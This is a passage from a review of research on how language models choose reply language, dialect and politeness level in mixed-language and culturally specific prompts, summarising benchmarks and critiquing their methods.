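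They built two kinds of prompt based on what they observed. In the *simple* setting, a single sentence contains both languages, as in "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" The Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". English supplies the grammar, which makes it the *matrix language*, and the expected reply is in English.

In the *complex* setting, the user gives an instruction in one language about a text in the other. One prompt contains an English passage on sampling methods, followed by a question in Korean about whether an AI wrote it. The expected reply is in Korean, because the user wants to understand something about the passage. If the user had asked in Korean for a rewrite of the passage, the expected reply would be in English, because a rewrite should stay in the passage's language.

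Six annotators, three native speakers of each language, determined which language each reply should be in. All had at least a basic command of the other language. They imagined that they had written each prompt themselves, chose the language they would want the reply in, and rated how bad a reply in the wrong language would be. The researchers kept only prompts on which at least two annotators agreed. For over 90% of these, annotators said that if the reply came in the wrong language, they would either demand a new reply or specify the language next time.

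In a pilot, annotators often disagreed about which language a model should use to answer requests such as "Write an essay about...", because their expectations could depend on whether the word "essay" was in English or Korean. The researchers reworded these requests as questions, so the benchmark covers the clearer cases. Real users probably write many prompts on which bilingual people would disagree.

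The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and three open 32-billion-parameter models (Qwen 2.5, EXAONE 4 and OLMo 3.1). A reply passed if most of its sentences were in the expected language, so a few borrowed terms didn't make it fail. Pass rates ranged from 60.9% to 85.8% in the simple setting and from 57.9% to 68.0% in the complex one. When the prompt named the language, every model scored close to 100%.

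Most of the failures were in the same direction. The table shows how often models replied in the matrix language of a mixed sentence. The researchers added the Chinese and Indonesian prompts as a check, but did not ask a panel of speakers what reply they would expect.

| Model | Korean sentence, English words | English sentence, Korean words | English sentence, Chinese words | English sentence, Indonesian words |
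|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 20.2% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100.0% | 21.5% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 97.3% | 71.7% | 79.4% | 44.4% |
| EXAONE 4 | 100.0% | 49.0% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 99.0% | 54.3% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

A few Korean words in an English question were usually enough to make the two commercial models reply in Korean. This is the opposite of the bias towards English reported in most multilingual research.

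The models' guess has some basis. Somebody who types Korean script in an English sentence can probably read Korean, and Koreans who put English terms into Korean sentences are surely more common than people who do the reverse. The judges of the English sentences also seem to have been native English speakers who knew some Korean, and a native Korean speaker who typed the same sentence might have been happy with a reply in either language. The result is still a problem for people learning Korean, who may get an answer they can't read.

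### The last word of the question

The models seem to rely on superficial cues. They replied in Korean more often when Korean letters made up a larger share of the English sentences with Korean words. They also tended to reply in the language of the last word, which in the question about warm-up sets is the Korean word for exercise. The first word had no comparable effect.

This cue works well for Korean, which puts the verb at the end, so a Korean sentence will usually end in Korean however many English nouns it contains. English sentences often end with a noun, the kind of word that *OLA* replaced. This difference in word order may explain part of the asymmetry in the table. Script can't explain all of it, because Indonesian uses the same alphabet as English.

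Instruction tuning made the bias stronger. The tuned versions of Qwen and OLMo replied in Korean more often than the base versions, including when they should have used English. Further training on problems with checkable answers partly reversed this, perhaps because the models were more likely to get them right in English.

Post-training also made characters from unrelated scripts more common. In replies to Korean sentences containing English words, their rate rose from 0.2% in the base OLMo model to 10.3% in the final model. One version, writing in Korean about Korea's liberation, spelled part of the word "colonialism" in Cyrillic.

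Asking models to think about the language first did not fix the problem, and in the simple setting it made most of them worse. Over 92% of replies were in the language the model had chosen, so the mistake was usually in the choice. Telling models in the prompt to reply in the language that supplies the grammar (the matrix language) had very uneven effects on the English sentences. Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate rose from 22% to 97% and GPT-5.1's from 24% to 41%, but Qwen 2.5's fell from 75% to 26%. Gemini could evidently already identify the matrix language but did not use it by default.

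The researchers then trained OLMo 3.1 on 1,079 pairs of replies to mixed questions. In each pair, the preferred reply was in the matrix language and the rejected one was in the other language. The pass rate rose from 57% to 66% for English sentences with Korean words. It also rose from 32% to 49% for English sentences with Chinese words, although the training included no Chinese. In the complex setting, results improved from 78% to 84% for Korean instructions about English text, but fell from 48% to 44% for English instructions about Korean text.

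*OLA* concludes that models have the ability to reply in the expected language but lack suitable training. The near-perfect scores when the language is named support this better than the retraining does, since the retrained model still replied in the wrong language to a third of the English sentences with Korean words. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.1, but there seem to be no published *OLA* results for them. Developers can easily change which language a model uses by default, so the scores in the table are a poor guide to how current models behave.

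### What happens inside the model

A model seems to determine the language of its reply late in its processing. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) used the *logit lens*, which converts the activity of any layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In Qwen-3-32B, these words were mostly English in the early and middle layers, and the language of the reply appeared only in the last ones. Retraining just the last layers, which hold 3% to 5% of the model's parameters, raised the share of replies in the intended language to over 98% in six languages without making the answers less accurate.

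However, Tamo and colleagues differ from *OLA* on which language users want. One of Tamo and colleagues' tests puts an English instruction before an exam question in a language such as Hindi, and counts a reply as consistent only if it is in the question's language. Before retraining, Qwen replied in that language 8% of the time on MMLU exam questions. Under the rule in *OLA*, a user who asks for an answer to a question wants it in the language of the instruction, so many of Qwen's English replies would have been in the right language.

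Each rule suits a different product. Users of an app for Hindi speakers want replies in Hindi, even if the developer wrote the app's hidden instructions in English. Someone who pastes a Hindi exam question into a chatbot and asks in English for help wants a reply in English. A model retrained to score 98% on the first kind of prompt might therefore do worse on the second.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, studied how models represent the mixed question itself. They used four versions of each factual question. For a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, one version was in English and one in Korean. A third was an English sentence with the title in Korean, and the fourth was a Korean sentence with the title in English. They then compared the model's internal activity for each mixed version with its activity for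 the two unmixed ones:

anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other-language version

A positive anchor bias means the model represents the mixed question more like the English one. The researchers adjusted the similarities for how similar each model's representations of unrelated questions are, and averaged over the upper half of the model's layers. Across ten models and nine languages paired with English, anchor bias averaged +0.25 for mixed questions with English grammar and −0.32 for those with the other language's grammar.

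Grammar alone doesn't produce this difference, because a sentence with English grammar also tends to contain more English words. The difference remained when Park and colleagues used only questions with a fairly even mix of words from the two languages. But when they changed only the word order, the language of the words determined which side the question fell on, and the grammar affected how far it fell to that side.

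Mixed questions also got worse answers on average than English ones, but better answers than questions entirely in the other language. Replies were scored out of 100 by how many words they shared with a reference answer. The average was 14.8 for English questions, 11.3 for mixed questions with English grammar, 8.7 for mixed questions with the other language's grammar, and 6.7 for questions entirely in the other language. Park and colleagues describe the drop from English as harm from mixing, but a Korean speaker who puts English terms into a Korean question is usually choosing between that and plain Korean, not between that and English.

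These scores may have the fault that Marwah and colleagues found. An answer in Korean script shares no words with an English reference answer, so if some replies were in the language of the question, part of the drop comes from the scoring method.

Park and colleagues improved the scores by pushing the model's activity for non-English words towards its activity for the English words in the same question. The questions tested general facts in English. This method might not help with local knowledge, since Han and colleagues found that steering a model towards English slightly lowered its accuracy on local questions.

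### Real sentences and altered ones

A model that understands mixed language may still be bad at producing it. Bilingual speakers have strong intuitions about where a switch between languages sounds natural, although linguists have no agreed theory of why. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, relied on those intuitions rather than a theory. They collected real mixed sentences, mostly from Twitter, and had a program translate one word or short phrase next to a switch into the other language. One German-English tweet reads "And I said maybe etwas leiser singen, sonst ruf ich die Polizei" (maybe sing a bit more quietly, or I'll call the police). The altered version has "a little" instead of *etwas*, which moves the switch to just before *leiser*.

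The two sentences form a *minimal pair*, because they differ in only one place. The collection has up to 1,000 pairs for each of 11 language combinations. A model passes a pair if it gives the real sentence a higher probability than the altered one, so guessing would score 50%. Bilingual people saw a sample of the pairs and chose the sentence they thought a person had written. These are the percentages for some of the combinations:

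| Languages | Bilingual participant | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and English | 75.1 | 63.0 | 75.4 |
| Spanish and English | 85.1 | 64.1 | 75.9 |
| Indonesian and English | 86.1 | 63.7 | 79.7 |
| Italian and English | 86.6 | 65.1 | 75.5 |
| Turkish and German | 87.6 | 61.6 | 77.3 |

The largest Llama model usually scored about ten points below people, though it matched the French speaker. In 22 of 335 German-English pairs, all three participants wrongly preferred the altered sentence, and the model tended to make the same mistake. Larger models generally did better, but size made little difference for Chinese-English, where the smallest model scored 66.2% and the largest 67.7%.

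A program made the alterations, so some have faults unrelated to switching. In a check of 100 German-English pairs, 84 were genuine mixed sentences with a clear meaning, and about three quarters of those made a fair comparison. In one pair, the program had translated a misspelled English word into correctly spelled German, so a reader could have picked out the real sentence by its typo. Only one person judged each language combination other than German and English. The method also needs access to a model's probabilities, which the companies behind the strongest models usually don't provide.

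A similar test of specialist writing seemed to produce the opposite result. For *ChiEngMixBench*, Yang, Wang and Luo (2026) collected Chinese discussions of computer science, where writers commonly keep English terms such as "logits" and "fine-tuning". They paired sentences containing the English term with versions using a Chinese equivalent. In the 1,167 most closely matched pairs, nine open models preferred the English term only 6% to 20% of the time.

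This may show that the models haven't learned how Chinese programmers write, but the method makes that uncertain. Yang and colleagues compared the average probability per token, while Sterner and Teufel compared the probability of whole sentences. Neither measure is neutral between a Chinese word and an English one, because both depend on how the words split into tokens. Averaging favours a term that splits into several tokens if the later ones are easy to guess from the first, whereas every extra token lowers the probability of the whole sentence.

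A small side experiment in the same paper gives another reason for caution. To check whether a model had seen the material in training, Yang and colleagues took 12 dated web passages and replaced one term in each. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct preferred the English term in two thirds of them, compared with 13% in the main test. The passages covered only six terms, which may be unusually common in English, but a gap this large suggests that the main result depends heavily on how the researchers chose and prepared the sentences.

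Yang and colleagues also scored how closely a model's longer answers matched the style of the discussions, including their share of English words. The score agreed closely with human ratings based on the same criteria, but when raters chose the more idiomatic of two answers, it predicted their choice in 38 of 74 cases, no better than chance. An answer can apparently contain a typical amount of English without using it where a specialist would.

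### Reasons to switch, tested in stories

Minimal pairs test where a switch sounds natural, but people also switch languages for a purpose. *CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this in fiction. It has 807 prompts for stories in Chinese that include some English: 407 ask for about 700 characters of text and 400 for about 4,000. Each prompt describes the people and the situation but lets the model decide when anyone switches.

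Three criteria apply to each switch between languages. Suppose Mei lives in Toronto and her brother Jun, who knows little English, stayed in Chengdu. Whenever he asks by phone when she will visit, she answers with the English word "soon". After several calls, he asks her in Chinese how many years a "soon" lasts, keeping her English word.

- **Licensing** is whether this speaker could make this switch to this listener. Jun's passes if the story has already shown him learning what the word means. It fails if he has had no contact with English.
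- **Contextual appropriateness** is how well the switch fits the moment. Jun's fits closely, because he is throwing Mei's own word back at her in an argument. It would fit much less well in a chat with a neighbour about the bus.
- **Functional gain** is what the switch adds. If Jun used the Chinese for "soon", he would lose the suggestion that Mei has been hiding behind English. A character who says "soon" only to sound modern would gain little from it.

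Each switch passes or fails on licensing, and a story's licensing score is five times the share of switches that pass. The other two criteria use a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means clear and adequate. Switches that matter more to the plot count up to three times as much. If Jun's question scores 4 for functional gain and changes the rest of the story, while a minor remark scores 2, the weighted average is (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 3.5, compared with an unweighted average of 3.

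A fourth score, also out of 5, covers the whole text. Two language models, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged every story. These are the results for five of the 12 models tested:

| Model | Licensing, long | Context, long | Gain, long | Whole text, long | Total out of 20, long | Total out of 20, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4.88 | 4.10 | 4.03 | 4.75 | 17.8 | 15.5 |
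| GPT-5.5 | 4.78 | 4.01 | 3.95 | 4.61 | 17.3 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.81 | 3.97 | 3.86 | 4.31 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.89 | 3.87 | 3.67 | 4.03 | 16.5 | 14.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 4.41 | 3.16 | 2.91 | 2.98 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 4.72 | 3.76 | 3.60 | 3.94 | 16.0 | 14.7 |

When models have a character use English, the character usually has a plausible background for it. Models do less well at making the English worth using, but the average score is still between 3 and 4, which means the judges found most switches at least adequate.

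The totals partly measure how well a model writes stories. For short stories, the whole-text score covers general literary quality, such as plot and imagery, and accounts for 1.19 points of the 1.91-point gap between the best model, GPT-5.5, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.5. For long stories, it also covers how the use of both languages develops. The separate scores are more useful for judging how a model switches between languages.

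As a check, three bilingual postgraduate students rated 324 of the stories. Their average scores put the stories in a similar order to the judges' scores, with correlations of 0.86 for short stories and 0.80 for long ones. This is good agreement for a matter of taste, but the correlations appear to be for total scores, so the students and judges may have agreed more about the quality of the stories than about the language switches.

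Jiang and colleagues also tested functional gain more directly. They prepared all-Chinese versions of 72 switches, had people review and correct them, and asked the judges to compare each version with the original. For switches that had scored high for gain, the judges preferred the original 57% of the time and the Chinese version 22% of the time, and called the rest ties. For low-scoring switches, they preferred the original only 30% of the time and called nearly half of the comparisons ties. The score therefore has some validity, but plain Chinese could often replace even a high-scoring switch.

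In this study, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the prompts, identified the switches and judged the stories, and was also one of the models tested. It scored short stories by models from its own family about half a point out of 20 higher than people did. Averaging the two judges' scores halves this bias to about a quarter of a point, roughly GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The order of the models stayed the same when the researchers left out GPT-5.6-Sol's scores for its own family, but small differences between the leading models still mean little. The gap between them and MiniMax is too large for this bias to explain.

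### From stories to conversation

Much of the mixed language in these tests comes from machines. GPT-4o inserted the foreign nouns in the simple prompts of *OLA*, and about 82% of the *CSWBench* prompts start from a synthetic collection. Park and colleagues took their mixed questions from *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), which controlled their grammar. Another set in that paper came from a model instructed to mix languages in a given percentage of the words and to "apply code-switching by force". Such prompts let researchers vary one thing at a time, but no speaker chose to switch languages in them, so they contain few of the social cues a real speaker would give.

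The range of languages is also narrow. Nearly all the evidence about choosing a language concerns English combined with one other language, most often Korean or Chinese. Sterner and Teufel's collection has only one combination without English, Turkish and German. *CodeMixBench* (Yang and Chai, 2025) covers 18 languages but mostly tests whether models understand mixed text. None of these studies covers switching between Papiamento, Dutch, Spanish and English, as a student in Aruba might.

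Mixing languages is also easier in fiction, where the characters can have a shared history. Jun's "soon" works because he has a sister in Toronto and a history of phone calls with her. When the lecturer in Willemstad switches to Papiamentu to talk about stew, he draws on a childhood that he and the student have in common. A chatbot that makes the same switch can draw only on what the user has told it and how the user writes. It could follow the user's own pattern of mixing, but some users may dislike even that, since a minority of Bawa and colleagues' participants thought less of a chatbot that mixed languages.

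## Can a model choose the right dialect and level of politeness?

Besides replying in the right language, a model has to choose the right *register*, the forms of a language that suit a situation or relationship, and often the right dialect. English speakers show politeness largely through optional words such as "please" and "sir". Speakers of Korean, Japanese and Javanese show their relationship to other people through verb forms or basic vocabulary, so even a plain sentence often has to express that relationship.

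The question "Where are you going?" comes out differently when the speaker is addressing a close friend and when the speaker is addressing an older teacher:

| Language | To a close friend | To an older teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | *Eodi ga?* | *Eodi gaseyo?* |
| Japanese | *Doko iku no?* | *Dochira e irasshaimasu ka?* |
| Javanese | *Kowé arep lunga menyang endi?* | *Panjenengan badhé tindak dhateng pundi?* |

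The Korean speaker changes the verb. *Ga* is in the casual level, called *hae*. In *gaseyo*, the final *-yo* marks the *haeyo* level, which is polite to the listener, while *-se-* shows respect for the person who is going. Speakers choose these separately, so someone asking a friend where the friend's grandmother is going can say *gasyeo*, which shows respect for the grandmother but is casual towards the friend. A third level, *hapsyo*, is more formal (*Eodi gasimnikka?*) and suits announcements and first meetings.

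Japanese *keigo*, or honorific speech, also has humble forms for the speaker's own side. A receptionist uses respectful verbs when she asks her manager where he is going. If a client phones, she uses humble verbs for the manager's actions, because she is speaking to an outsider about someone in her own group.

To address a teacher, the Javanese speaker replaces all five words, moving from everyday *ngoko* to polite *krama*. The teacher may well answer in *ngoko*, since the relationship is unequal. A model can't find the right level by copying the user, because a teacher who writes to a student in *ngoko* expects *krama* back.

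### Telling a Korean assistant how to speak

The task is easiest when the developer simply tells the model which level to use. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, tested this with questions that Korean drivers might ask an in-car assistant about the route or the vehicle. They assigned each question one of the three levels at random and instructed 11 models to reply in it. A reply failed if even one sentence was in another level. These are the pass rates for some of the models:

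| Model | Casual (*hae*) | Polite (*haeyo*) | Formal (*hapsyo*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 81% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 83% | 49% |
| EXAONE 4 | 82% | 34% | 77% |
| Kanana 1.5 | 77% | 7% | 29% |
| Average of all 11 | 85% | 47% | 65% |

The models often confused the two polite levels. The five models from Korean companies, including EXAONE and Kanana, averaged only 27% on *haeyo*, compared with 64% for the other six. *Haeyo* is the most common style of polite conversation in Korea, so their training data surely included plenty of it. They may just follow instructions about style less strictly.

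The rule is also stricter than Korean speakers are. A shop assistant may greet a customer in *hapsyo* and then explain the product in *haeyo*, and nobody would find that rude. A carmaker may still want one uniform voice for its brand, which the test measures fairly. The formal level was also harder for people to judge. All three annotators agreed on whether a sample reply was casual in 98 of 101 cases, but on whether it was in *hapsyo* in only 40 of 54. Jeong and colleagues didn't score any replies written by people, so there is no human pass rate for comparison.

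### Inferring the level in Japanese

Users rarely specify a level of politeness, so a model usually has to infer it from the relationship between speaker and listener. Braun (2026) built a small Japanese test of this, J-PragEval, in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*. Of its 224 items, 56 concern honorifics, and the rest cover dropped subjects, verbs that depend on whose side the speaker is on, and indirect refusals. Each item has two scenarios with similar content but different social situations, such as a junior employee speaking to a client's senior manager. Braun then checked which of two continuations TinySwallow, a Japanese model with 1.5 billion parameters, assigned a higher probability.

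On honorifics, the model favoured the correct continuation in 55% of the first scenarios and 34% of the second, when guessing would give 50%. Braun instead emphasises that the model's choice changed with the scenario in 93% of items. These three figures can't all be right. They correspond to 31, 19 and 52 of the 56 items. If the same continuation is correct in both scenarios, the choice can have changed in at most 31 + 19 = 50 items. If the correct continuation differs between scenarios, it can have changed in at most 44.

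A second result is easier to interpret. A simple classifier identified which kind of scenario the model had read 96% of the time, using the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. That activity evidently differs between the scenarios, but the classifier may only be detecting a word like "client". Braun proposes using this difference as a steering vector, which would be a good test of whether the model uses the information, but he hasn't run that experiment yet. The study has no human baseline, and Braun wrote the items himself, so it is more useful as a design than as evidence about Japanese models in general.

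### Polite Javanese is harder to read

A model that can't understand a register is unlikely to use it well. For *LORAXBENCH*, Aji and Cohn (2025) had native speakers translate Indonesian test material into 19 local languages, with both casual and polite versions for Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese. The six tasks include answering questions about a passage, drawing inferences and translating into Indonesian.

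In Javanese, every model did better in *ngoko* than in *krama* on every task. Of all the words in a matching pair of sentences, only about one in nine appears in both. In Sundanese and Madurese, neither register was consistently easier. Aji and Cohn suggest that this reflects what people write online. Even the Javanese Wikipedia is mostly in *ngoko*, while Sundanese and Madurese speakers use their polite registers online more often.

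That explanation is plausible, and it would mean that models lack ability in *krama*. But the test doesn't include human scores for each register, so some of the polite versions may simply be harder. It also doesn't check whether a model would choose *krama* when addressing a teacher. Farhansyah and colleagues (2025) tested Javanese conversation and found that models struggled with most politeness levels and favoured certain ones regardless of the speakers' roles.

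### Who gets an honorific in Hindi and Bengali

Some languages make speakers choose how much respect to show even for people who aren't present. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* if the speaker wants to show respect and *vah chikitsak hai* otherwise. Anyone writing a Hindi or Bengali encyclopedia article about a person has to make this choice.

*Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examined the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia articles each in Hindi and Bengali. GPT-4o labelled the honorific forms, and its labels agreed with people's on 93% of a Hindi sample and 85% of a Bengali one. Honorifics appeared in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. The articles usually used them for gods and famous people, but often not for animals, children or villains. R. E. Dyer, the British officer responsible for the Amritsar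 massacre of 1919, was also described without them.

Hindi articles also used honorific forms for men more often than for women. Based on the published ratios, the rates were about 82% for male subjects and 68% for female ones, compared with 88% and 85% in Bengali. The gap in Hindi remained after controlling for fame, age and other features. For instance, the Nobel laureate Malala Yousafzai gets honorific forms in Bengali but not in Hindi.

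Six models then wrote short descriptions of similar subjects, either directly in Hindi and Bengali or by writing in English and then translating. When GPT-4o translated its own English text about named subjects into Hindi, it used honorifics only 56% of the time. English sentences don't indicate respect, so the model had to add it. The paper also concludes that most models overuse honorifics in Bengali, but it swaps the two Wikipedia percentages it uses for comparison, so only the Hindi result is reliable.

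Evaluators can't treat Wikipedia's use of honorifics as the correct answer. In a small survey, native speakers disagreed about how often to use honorifics for the same subjects. A model that matched the Hindi articles exactly would also use honorifics less often for women than for men. Developers can reasonably want a model to recognize that pattern without following it.

### When a polite offer is not an offer

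A model can use the correct polite forms and still misunderstand a polite exchange. In Iran, a taxi driver may refuse the fare and tell the passenger to be his guest. He expects to be paid, and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. This is *taarof*, a system of ritual offers, refusals and self-deprecation in which people often say the opposite of what they want.

"We Politely Insist" (Gohari Sadr et al., 2025) tests models on 450 role-play scenarios about everyday situations of this kind. The model is given the place, the roles and the other person's last remark, and has to respond. Some scenarios don't call for *taarof*, so a model can't succeed by always insisting. When *taarof* was appropriate, native Persian speakers responded suitably 82% of the time, compared with 60% for people of Iranian heritage who had grown up elsewhere and 42% for non-Iranians. The five models scored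 between 34% and 42%, about the same as the non-Iranians. Each human group had only 11 people, but the gap between native speakers and models is far too large to be explained by the small samples.

Ordinary politeness scores didn't reveal the problem. A program that rates politeness classified about 85% of the replies from Meta's Llama 3 as polite, but only 42% met Iranian expectations. For example, thanking the driver warmly and keeping the money is polite in form but doesn't meet those expectations.

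The models were also more capable than their scores in English suggested. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 37% to 69% when the scenarios were in Persian. Training Llama 3 on pairs of good and bad replies raised its score from 37% to about 80%, close to the native speakers' level. The English prompts had apparently led the models to follow English manners, much as English questions that don't name a country lead models to answer with facts about America.

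### Three separate skills in Arabic

Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic at school. A model that serves them needs to understand the dialect, answer questions in it correctly, and write it when appropriate. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another.

*DIALECTALARABICMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) measures how accurately models answer questions in Arabic dialects. Translators put 3,135 English exam questions into Standard Arabic and the Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan dialects. The researchers then tested 19 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 62.8% in English, 51.9% in Standard Arabic and 47.7% in the dialects, where guessing would give 25%. The models scored lowest in Moroccan (45.0%), the dialect that shares the fewest words with Standard Arabic.

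The models' scores fell much more from English to Arabic than from Standard Arabic to a dialect. But the questions cover subjects such as virology and international law, and the translators kept standard terms where speakers would use them. A conversation about a family argument would contain more dialect, and models might do worse on it.

The models could answer these questions without being able to identify the dialect. Given six options, they chose the correct dialect 18% of the time on average, barely better than chance. Models that were better at identifying dialects were not reliably better at answering questions in all of them.

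*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) introduces 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 countries to test how well models understand and reply. Each conversation has a version in Standard Arabic and one in the local dialect. In one task, the model picks the culturally appropriate next line from three options, so it has to follow the conversation and know the custom. In another, it writes the next line itself in the dialect of a named country, and a program checks whether the line matches that dialect.

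| Model | Picks the right line, Standard Arabic | Picks the right line, dialect | Writes in the requested dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% | 50.5% |
| SILMA 9B | 78.3% | 71.6% | 7.8% |
| Hala 9B | 77.9% | 73.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 16.4% |

The two commercial models understood dialect and Standard Arabic about equally well. Their writing scores look poor, but the program had to identify one country's dialect from a single line, and many lines would sound natural in several countries. Even when GPT-5 was told to write Standard Arabic, the program recognised its output as Standard Arabic only 72% of the time.

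That measure is probably too strict, and the study's other measure is probably too generous. For the second measure, GPT-5 rated the replies and gave its own dialect writing 0.96 out of 1. When it rated translations into dialect, it gave its own 4.5 out of 5 and the native speakers' 3.9. Only speakers of each dialect could judge how good GPT-5's replies are.

The smaller models' failures are harder to explain away. Al Kautsar and colleagues also scored each translation from 0 to 1 by how far it departed from Standard Arabic. The native speakers' translations into dialect averaged 0.61, as did GPT-5's. Hala's averaged 0.06, so it wrote Standard Arabic even though the prompt named the dialect. Yet Hala picked the right line in almost three quarters of the dialect conversations.

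### From Cairo to Upper Egypt

Most tests treat "Egyptian Arabic" as one dialect, and in practice that means the speech of educated people in Cairo. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, compared this Cairene variety with Sa'idi, the dialect of Upper Egypt, which many Egyptians stereotype as rural and uneducated. They replaced features in Sa'idi sentences with their Cairene equivalents, usually one at a time. They also made a version with a meaningless form in the same place. For example, they replaced the future prefix with *d-*, which doesn't mark the future in any Arabic dialect.

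Across 134 such sets, four of the five models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so about half the time. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi version was still more probable than the nonsense version about 90% of the time. The models could distinguish Sa'idi forms from nonsense, but they gave Cairene forms a higher probability even when the rest of the sentence was Sa'idi. Training on internet text would produce this pattern if few people write Sa'idi online.

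The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The researchers edited single features in questions from three Arabic exam collections and tested three models. Jais 2 8B scored 65.4% when Standard Arabic questions contained Cairene features, 64.3% with Sa'idi features and 62.4% with nonsense forms. Across all models and collections, one Sa'idi feature changed accuracy by +0.1 to −1.7 points compared with its Cairene equivalent. Changing several features at once lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Jais showed the most consistent loss, while many of the differences for the other two models could be due to chance.

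Eida and colleagues also report that, on one collection, NileChat 4B got 35% of the questions wrong in their Sa'idi version after answering them correctly in the Cairene one. The reverse happened with 32% of the questions. Most of these errors come from a small model changing its answers whenever the wording changes, and only the difference between the two figures could be bias against Sa'idi. Questions written entirely in Sa'idi, with its own vocabulary, would be a tougher and more realistic test.

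### Missing ability or a default

A model may answer an Egyptian in Standard Arabic because it cannot write Egyptian Arabic, or because its training made Standard Arabic the default. Training it on more Egyptian Arabic text would help if it lacks the ability, but a single line in the prompt might be enough to change a default.

"AL-QASIDA" (Robinson and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on eight Arabic dialects. It scored whether replies were in the right dialect separately from how fluent they were and how well the model understood its input. The models understood dialect better than they produced it, largely because they defaulted to Standard Arabic. When they did write in dialect, their fluency was not the problem. Adding a few examples to the prompt led them to use much more dialect, while instruction tuning seemed to have strengthened the default to Standard Arabic.

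By contrast, Hala and the other small models in Al Kautsar and colleagues' study seem to lack the ability to produce the requested dialect, at least at that size. An explicit instruction naming the country didn't help, and Gemma 2 matched the requested dialect 16.4% of the time before further training and 17.0% afterwards.

In Altakrori and colleagues' test, where models only had to answer questions, telling them which dialect a question was in lowered accuracy by about two points, and by up to 16 points for one Gemma model. The prompt's wording may partly explain the drop, because "about abstract algebra in the Egyptian dialect" could suggest that the dialect was part of the subject.

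The politeness failures also have more than one likely cause. Models mishandled *taarof* in English prompts mostly because of a wrong default, since they did much better when prompted in Persian. They seem to lack the ability to use *krama*, because they had trouble even reading it. The Korean case falls in between. The models mixed levels despite clear instructions, but models built in Korea can hardly lack examples of *haeyo*. Asking a model to correct its own failed replies would help settle this. If it can turn every sentence into *haeyo* on a second attempt, it knows the forms and merely loses track of them while writing. All of these studies used models that are now at least a generation old, and failures from losing track may disappear sooner than those caused by a shortage of text.

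### Should a model answer in the user's dialect?

A model that can use a dialect shouldn't necessarily do so. Blaschke and colleagues (2024), in "What Do Dialect Speakers Want?", surveyed more than 300 speakers of dialects and regional languages related to German. Respondents were keener on technology that understands dialect, such as a voice assistant, than on technology that produces it, so many evidently wanted to speak dialect to a machine without having it reply in dialect.

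Imitating a dialect easily goes wrong, which is one reason to be cautious. Eida and colleagues cite a study by Fleisig and colleagues (2024) in which native speakers of ten varieties of English judged replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models often misused or exaggerated features of the less prestigious varieties, and speakers took this as mockery. Even a flawless imitation might be unwelcome, because a chatbot doesn't come from any region or community.

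Always answering in the standard form also has drawbacks. It implies that users' own dialect is acceptable for questions but not for answers. Some users will switch to the standard themselves, as students in Curaçao wrote to chatbots in English, and developers will then have even less dialect text to train on. Eida and colleagues describe the same cycle for Sa'idi speakers, who may avoid their dialect online because others look down on it.

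We also can't infer Arabic speakers' preferences from the German survey. Many speakers of German dialects also use Standard German in everyday conversation, but almost nobody grows up speaking Modern Standard Arabic at home, so an assistant that uses it to chat about dinner can sound like a newsreader. An Egyptian might well prefer a reply in Egyptian Arabic. But the model will probably write the Cairo dialect, which a user from Upper Egypt may like less than either Standard Arabic or their own Sa'idi dialect.

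The safest policy is for a model to understand as many dialects as possible and let users choose which one it replies in. Until they choose, it could use whatever form strangers in that place normally use when writing to each other, which may be standard German in Munich and Egyptian Arabic in a Cairo group chat. It could choose its level of politeness the same way. The Korean user who took offence when ChatGPT replied informally had never asked it to change, and a polite default would have avoided the problem, with little downside for users who wanted it to talk like a friend.

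## What makes a test of cultural language use valid?

A test is valid for a purpose if its scores support the conclusion people want to draw from them. A Swedish translation of an American biology exam may be a valid test of which of two models knows more biology in Swedish, but not of which knows more about Sweden. Anyone who builds a test of cultural language use has to decide where the questions come from, what kind of answer to ask for, how to score it and who judges what counts as a good answer. If any of these decisions is wrong, people may mistake its effect on the scores for a fact about the model.

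### Translated questions and local ones

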